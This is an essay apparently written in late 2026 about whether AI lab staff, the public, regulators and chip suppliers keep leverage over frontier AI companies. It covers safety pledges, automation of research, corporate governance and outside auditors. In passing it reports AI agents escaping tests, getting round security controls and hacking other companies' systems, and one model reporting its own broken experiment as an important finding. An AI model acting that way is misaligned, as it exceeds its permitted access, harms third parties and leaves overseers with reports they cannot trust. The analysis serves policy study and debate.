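The same week Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept two other commitments under much heavier pressure. It had a Department of Defense contract worth up to $200 million, and it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to allow any lawful use.

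This time the government was the powerful party, and it needed Anthropic's cooperation as a supplier. Anthropic's leverage depended on how easily the government could replace it. When Anthropic refused to give in, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with every firm that worked for the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that evening.

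Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. They warned that the government was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in. Altman said OpenAI's agreement respected the same limits, but it allowed all lawful uses, and critics doubted the limits would hold. Within days, OpenAI added explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans. The employees and critics had therefore won better terms, but they had not persuaded OpenAI to refuse.

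Anthropic sued. On 26 March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the label and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel decision made under a different law while it considered the case. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's freedom to refuse, but it did not protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon could buy similar models from another company.

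Anthropic probably found these limits easier to keep than its promise to pause because they did not slow down its next model. It also gained customers from the dispute, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the deadline. Keeping the limits could still have cost Anthropic a great deal, so this is evidence that a company will sometimes keep a commitment despite that risk.

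### Pacing the Frontier, July to December 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by AI staff, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It asked the US government to back an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

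The statement had 1,134 signatories when it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the first day's list (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some signatories had doubts about the idea. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

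The signatories included executives, so this was hardly a case of workers pressuring their employers. The staff asked the government for help and did not threaten to withhold their work if nothing happened. OpenAI's employees had made that threat in 2023 and got what they wanted in five days.

Over the next four months, companies slowed down a little and proposed a good deal more:

- In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security controls and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports. Amodei published an essay that month urging the industry to slow down.
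- In October, Anthropic said that it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
- On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was collecting its evidence when Amodei made his appeal.
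- On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of that, which gives a rough idea of how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to do the same.

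Nolan describes growing pressure on Anthropic before the delay. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. It is hard to know whether the critics influenced the decision. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

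By early December 2026 the US government had opened a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and had obtained voluntary commitments from companies, but Amodei was still asking Congress for a law on the pace of development. The means to slow every company at once, which the signatories had asked for in July, did not yet exist.

### The companies' case against pausing alone

AI companies argue that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. A careful company three months ahead of a rival with weaker safeguards could delay its next model by six weeks and still finish first. If it delayed by six months, the rival would finish three months before it, and the first model with the new capabilities would be the less safe one. The careful company would also have less money for safety research and less influence over any rules that follow.

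In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of pausing AI development. It warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that companies could hide a training run far more easily than a country could hide missile silos (Quartz, 2026). It therefore wanted several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. OpenAI's view was that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

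The argument is sound, but companies sometimes use it to justify more than it supports. It gives a company reason to avoid a pause longer than its lead, but not to refuse a shorter one. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up a good part of a typical lead but not necessarily all of it.

The argument also assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, and every company can believe that about itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. A leader that slowed down might therefore also slow its followers a little, because they would have less to copy and less to fear.

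The argument also does not apply to a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if competition really prevents it from keeping stronger commitments. Amodei's November 2026 proposals partly address that criticism.

### Lost leverage and competition as explanations

Companies may have broken their promises because staff lost the leverage that had won them, which would lower *L* in the inequality. Another plausible explanation is that competition made the promises too burdensome to keep, which would raise *g*, the gain from breaking them.

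| Commitment | Who pressed for it | Who could enforce it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on weapons work, 2018 | About 4,000 staff | Google's managers | Removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI's 20 per cent for alignment, 2023 | Nobody openly; it helped recruitment | OpenAI's managers | Team dissolved in 2024, reportedly without the computing power |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Its own leaders, with governments encouraging such policies | Anthropic's leaders and board | Removed in 2026 |
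| Anthropic's limits on military use | Its own leaders | Anthropic, by refusing to supply; courts in part | Kept in February 2026 despite threats |

The timing of the broken promises only partly fits the theory that companies broke them mainly because their staff had lost leverage. Google is a partial fit, since its workforce as a whole had less leverage in 2025 than in 2018. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers, even though AI was already writing much of their code. OpenAI's alignment team failed to get its promised computing power only months after the staff had shown that they could bring down a board.

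If competition were the main cause, we would expect companies to drop the promises that would slow them down relative to rivals, keep the others, write exceptions for what rivals do, and welcome rules that bind everyone. Nearly all of this happened. Anthropic removed the promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards, and both it and OpenAI wrote exceptions based on rivals' behaviour. Google and Anthropic each cited competition as a reason for changing course, and more than a thousand employees of rival companies asked for a way to slow down together.

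The reasons companies give are weak evidence by themselves, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise has become inconvenient. Competition also doesn't explain everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, though only for six weeks. OpenAI had also halted training after serious security failures. Companies seem willing to pause briefly without waiting for their rivals, especially after a scare.

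Competition can also give staff more bargaining power, because they can leave for another company. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If companies came to compete mainly for chips and electricity instead of people, they would still be under pressure to cut corners on safety but would lose this incentive to improve it.

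Competition therefore explains the reversals to date better than lost leverage does, but those reversals don't show what would happen if researchers became dispensable, because companies still need them. Staff bargaining now could address the loss of leverage by getting a firm promise from their own company before they are replaced. Competition would still give the company a reason to break that promise, so staff also need a promise that covers its rivals and someone outside all the companies who can enforce it.

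## How much AI companies still depend on people

AI companies broke several promises while they still needed their researchers, so it matters how long they will keep needing them. The companies hold most of the evidence on this, and each published figure covers only part of a researcher's job. The public's leverage comes from votes, permits and money, and parts of it could last much longer than the researchers' leverage.

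### Measures of automated AI research

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, up from the 80 per cent reported in June in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided it was needed or who checked it. People also use AI to produce code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. An earlier post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave this as the reason for its guess that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even where AI wrote 90 per cent of the code.

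Suppose a project takes ten days, five for coding and five for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half days, a speedup of only 1.8 times. Thomas Kwa of METR has used this kind of model to work out what Anthropic's rising code output implies about its research, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

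Anthropic's second figure, which covers whole tasks, is an estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

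Claude was therefore assessing its own work, based on whatever people had written down. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in the share of work Claude "led" may also exaggerate the change. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and if many tasks were just below the threshold for "led", a modest improvement would have moved them past it. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if companies agreed to slow down.

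Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested something closer to scientific judgement. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, and had at least two human experts attempt each problem. The model or expert chose the experiments and a separate AI wrote the code, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A model that needed 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour result would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

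Models have improved much less at getting a better final result. If we ignore how much computing they used, their results relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The test also gives them the problem and quick feedback. Choosing a problem is a large part of a senior researcher's job, and models seem weaker at it. In an Anthropic test with 92 pairs of safety research proposals, models agreed with experienced researchers' preferences about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for other researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

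The research group Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which shows that work with a decent mark can still be unusable. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

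Epoch's result partly reflects how it picks tasks, since leaving out what AI can already do makes AI look worse. For example, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Epoch can also test only public models, and the companies have stronger ones. Still, the results are easy to reconcile with Jaffe and Sherburn's. AI does well when someone has defined the problem and experiments can be scored, but people still do much of the work of defining problems.

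The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers reported "signs of life".

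That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so outsiders may find it even harder to follow progress.

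Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures and forecasts that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds this consistent with other methods and sees no clear bottleneck. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. The tests of judgement suggest it may be harder, but researchers who want to bargain would be unwise to plan on having more than a year or two.

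### Why a few people can gain leverage while most lose it

A company can come to depend more on some of its staff even as it depends less on its staff as a whole. In the ten-day project, human judgement took half the time before AI sped up the coding and 91 per cent afterwards. An hour's delay by the person who decides what to try next now holds up far more work than before.

A hypothetical AI company has 1,000 researchers, 20 of whom set its direction. If those 20 resign today, several hundred colleagues know the work well enough to take over. Once AI can do the work of the other 980, they could all threaten to quit without causing much trouble. After they leave or move to other jobs, the 20 direct thousands of AI agents, and nobody else understands the whole system. If replacing the 20 then takes two months, the company could lose most of a typical lead over its rivals.

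Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that AI companies still depend on people. In about 400,000 sessions in which customers used Claude to write software, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. These were customers, not Anthropic's researchers, but experts directing AI at a frontier company probably have a similar advantage.

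The people who check AI's work could be just as hard to replace. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look and pass about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. If those reviewers refused to sign off on a system they thought unsafe, the company would have to find other reviewers or admit that nobody had checked it.

This kind of leverage has several weaknesses. A small group costs less to buy off than a large one. A retention bonus of $50 million each would cost $1 billion for 20 people and $50 billion for 1,000. The people at the top are also likely to own the most shares and to have chosen the strategy they would be objecting to. And each decision they make leaves a record from which AI can learn to make the next one, so they may lose their leverage by doing their jobs.

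Losing the other 980 also removes the kind of leverage that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, when employees threatened to quit. A similar threat would put little pressure on a company if AI could do the employees' work.

### Hiring, pay and departures in 2026

Companies were still competing hard for well-known researchers in 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic the same week. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, had joined Anthropic in May. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, said in July that she was leaving because she was exhausted.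 Two days later, it was reported that OpenAI had hired her to lead its work on AI that improves itself, which could end the demand for human researchers.

Money explains many of these moves. Google pays its staff partly in shares of a company already worth more than $4 trillion, so the share price is unlikely to multiply. Researchers who joined OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public could hope for much larger gains, as 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026) explains. Google paid about $2.7 billion in a 2024 licensing deal that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, but he stayed only about 20 months. Amodei has warned colleagues that more and more people are joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission.

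Paying staff in shares has mixed effects on their leverage. It discourages them from doing anything that would lower the share price, such as striking over safety. But once they have sold some shares, they can afford to resign. It also ties hiring to the stock market, because a company whose shares have fallen has less to offer recruits.

All this evidence concerns a small number of famous people, so we can infer little from it about ordinary engineers. People with a strong bargaining position also won't necessarily use it for safety, although some have tried. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their own companies. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are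 too unsafe*). Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, and researchers feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

### Public consent

Most Americans want rules on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. In a Pew survey that year, half of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Both surveys came before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so they may understate current concern. But people can tell a pollster they want regulation without acting on it, and the public's leverage depends on how many will change how they vote, how they spend or where they live over the issue.

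Local residents have given AI companies the most trouble so far. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $98 billion of data centre projects in the United States that local opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer can look for a friendlier town. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre. The developer changed the design to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. Local residents can delay a data centre and make it more expensive, but they would need allies in many other places to stop the industry from building.

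Electricity bills turn local complaints about data centres into wider ones. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices in Georgia, a state with many new data centres, after a campaign about rising bills. The party's gains in Congress a year later may give critics of AI more influence. But President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a federal law will probably still need support from both parties. Congress can demand documents without the president's agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says it should want to see METR's full report.

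Companies also need investors, because chips and data centres must be paid for long before revenue from customers covers their cost. OpenAI decided in September 2026 to delay selling shares to the public, around the time Altman and Amodei both called for slower development (NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)). Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Investors could refuse to fund a company that takes reckless risks, but they could also punish one that falls behind. They did not, however, punish Anthropic for its delay in November.

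Customers have considerable leverage over any one company but much less over the industry. Businesses supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and a business that dislikes one supplier can usually buy a similar model from another. The Pentagon did so in February 2026, when it wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept. Customers who want more safety can switch just as easily, but the company they leave may sell to someone else. To restrain the whole industry, customers would have to stop buying AI, and many firms now rely on it.

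### Whether a company that sells less needs less consent

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to stop releasing their most capable models to the public and use them only internally. Mills says their reason is safety, because they have found the strongest models hard to control in internal tests. The change would also affect what the companies need from other people.

A company that sold nothing would have no customers to offend. Outsiders would also know less about its models, because independent researchers could not try them. That matters because companies do not always use their normal safeguards internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that outsiders cannot fully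 trust the companies' own accounts of how safe their models are. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Some people expect AI companies to keep their best models for themselves and sell products made with them, such as business services or help with scientific research. A company that did this would still have to pay for its computers. If it used its AI to design medicines, it would need the consent of drug regulators and patients, but would have less to fear from people who worry about AI. If it earned too little from its products, it would need more money from investors or a government, and would have to satisfy a few very powerful backers instead of millions of customers.

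An AI company that sold less to the public would probably still need consent from others over the next few years, but whose consent matters could change. Ordinary people could still vote and have a say over building permits, but they would lose some of their influence as customers. If a government became the main customer for a secret model, it would have a strong reason to protect the company from the public.

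### Chips, power and construction

AI companies also need things that AI cannot yet make without people. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Builders and electricians construct the data centres, and utilities supply the power. AI companies would still need these suppliers and workers even if AI did all the research.

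The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people will have a great deal of leverage when human-level AI arrives. They own the computers, the capital and the factories, and can do physical work that the first such systems will find difficult. An AI-run company could in theory build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying power from humans. Companies that worked within human laws would outcompete those that did not, as long as the laws were not too burdensome. Patel compares this to American workers whose taxes support retired people. Few would give a fifth of their income to a stranger, but they pay because the alternatives are worse, though they might leave the country if the tax were 99 per cent.

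That may work for bargaining between humanity and AI systems. It helps much less with bargaining between the public and an AI company, because most people don't own a chip factory or a power station. The owners may be the AI company's partners or the company itself. The comparison with retired people also depends on a society that still needs nearly everyone else. Critics of Patel's argument point out that workers' share of national income has changed little for over a century, and they find it hard to name a group that lost all its economic power but kept its political power.

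The inputs also differ in how long they give their suppliers leverage. Builders lose theirs when they finish a data centre, while chipmakers keep theirs longer because a company that wants to stay ahead needs new chips every few years. A data centre needs electricity every hour, so whoever controls the supply can shut it down at any time, unless the company has built its own power station. Robots that could build and maintain all of this would remove the leverage that comes from physical work, but a government would still control land, permits and exports for as long as it could enforce its decisions.

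Patel also warns that strict rules in one country could push AI development to another. Control over chips is less vulnerable to this than control over building sites, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere far more easily than it can find an alternative to ASML.

### Signs that dependence is ending

The table gives the latest readings as of early December 2026. The first four signs concern staff, and the others concern the public and physical inputs.

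| Sign to watch for | Latest reading |
|---|---|
| AI leads most of a company's research and development | 26 per cent at Anthropic in August, by its own estimate |
| AI makes major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people | Not at Anthropic by October, though researchers saw early signs |
| AI judges which research is worth doing as well as experts do | About 60 per cent agreement with experts on safety proposals, against 77 per cent for other researchers |
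| Companies stop competing for senior researchers | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing in the summer |
| Companies keep their best models for internal use | Staff are debating it; Anthropic has stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters improve |
| Companies can pay for new data centres without outside investors | Anthropic has just sold shares to the public; OpenAI has delayed doing so |
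| Machines build and maintain data centres, power stations and chip factories | People still do most of this work |

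## What the legal texts would bind

As of December 2026, frontier AI companies are constrained by a few laws, their own charters, outside assessors, export rules on chips and a set of promises to the White House. Whether any of these would still bind a company that no longer needed staff or customers depends on who can revoke the constraint, who enforces it, whether the enforcer relies on the company, and whether the constraint expires. Several would constrain a company much less if it stopped selling to the public. All of these companies still sell to the public, so this makes little difference today.

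### Public oversight

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has held these powers over companies that make general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the companies, test their models or appoint experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

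Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate over a full year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue. A company might pay that to stay ahead of its rivals, but losing the European market would do it much more harm.

Both penalties depend on sales. If a company sold nothing anywhere, the maximum fine would fall to €15 million, and an order to leave the European market would cost it nothing. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. According to the act's preamble, the riskiest models should always be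 covered, but a preamble cannot override the articles. The first cases will therefore strongly affect how the act applies to models that companies don't release.

The AI Act has no expiry date and is fairly hard to weaken. The Commission would have to propose a change, and the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, would have to agree. The Commission does not rely on AI companies for money. But Europe gets the best models from American companies, and European governments might hesitate if a company threatened to withdraw its models.

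California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires openness. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who manage serious risks if they report a danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes last quarter.

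The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This spares small firms, but a company funded by investors that used its models only for its own research could also fall below the threshold, however dangerous the models were. The protection for employees would also do less if few employees were left to report anything. Legislators could fix the first problem by basing all the duties on the computing power used in training, which SB 53 already uses to define a frontier model.

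New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. State legislators can repeal these laws by ordinary majorities with the governor's agreement, and Congress can override all of them with a single statute, much as it overrode the treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche.

No comparable federal law exists yet. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier companies to include outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The requirement covers development, not just sales, so it could still apply to a company with no customers. But if Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

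The federal government instead has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here means AI in general. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it asks for four levels of checks on each company, among them independent supervision at board level and evaluation by outsiders, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

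The accord came without dates, but the White House published them on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

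A president who wanted to enforce the accord could pressure a company in other ways, as Trump did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But Basu writes that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so he has his own reasons to want the companies to move fast. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

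If public enforcement is weak, the people who control a company matter more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. Three of them carry power but no claim on the company's profits:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.
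- A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single Class F share. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters.

Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 per cent, and partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares with no vote.

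The trust's power has grown. In 2023, the plan was for it to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust now names four of the seven directors. The trustees elect their own successors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. They therefore have less to gain than most people at Anthropic when the company takes risks.

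The trustees' power is also indirect. Bilanz reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives it no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who disliked a decision would mostly have to work through the directors they had chosen. The four trustees serving in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

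Outsiders cannot easily tell how secure the trust is. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate it. When loops (2026) wrote the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the company's charter contained no such power, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

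If that reading is right, the trust is safer while Anthropic has many employees, because the founders would have to persuade them before removing it. Anthropic now has thousands. If AI reduced that number to 20, and only current employees could vote Class E shares, the founders would need to persuade far fewer people, most of whom they would probably have chosen themselves.

The founders' share ends once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Once the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. That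 would slow down anyone who tried to replace the board, whether to drop safeguards or to restore them.

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue if directors neglect this duty, and in a listed company they need to own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so about 22,500 would have been enough. A group of researchers could easily hold that many between them. They would probably struggle to win, because courts defer to directors who have considered the question in good faith, but the right to sue is one of the few forms of leverage they would keep after they left or the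 company stopped needing their work.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the reorganisation, and OpenAI made several commitments to them in return for their consent. A safety committee of the foundation can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. When deciding safety questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

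OpenAI would need the attorneys general to agree before it could get out of these undertakings, whereas Google and Anthropic got out of theirs by editing a policy. The attorneys general are elected officials with their own staff and the power to sue. But an expert quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask them to change the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. California would have some reason to agree, because it collects a lot of tax from technology companies and their staff.

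The foundation may also be a less independent check than it looks, since at first nearly all its directors sat on the corporation's board. The power to stop a release would not apply to a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the committee would have to rely on its broader power to require safeguards.

Automation could strengthen bodies like these in one way. OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out in 2023 because the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems did the work, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. This would help only if the systems followed the board's instructions. If the chief executive alone controlled them, the board's vote might have no effect.

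### Outside assessors

Since October 2026, six people from METR have had access to Anthropic's systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings without the companies' approval, although both companies can remove confidential information and OpenAI can ask for a delay.

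Comparing AI assessors to bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. AI assessors have access by agreement, and their only power is to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October report, so even the right to publish seems less useful than it sounds.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Those tools include measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A law like the FRONTIER Act could stop companies from ending testers' access, but someone would still need the power to act on the results. Without that power, a tester's report would put pressure on a company mainly by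 alarming customers, investors and voters, and a company that needed none of them could ignore it.

### Chips as a source of leverage

People who control the supply of advanced chips can hold back an AI company without being its employees or customers. If they stop selling to it, the company can still run the chips it has, so it falls behind gradually. For example, if a rival starts with the same computing power and doubles it every year, a company that can't buy new chips would have half as much as the rival after one year and a quarter after two.

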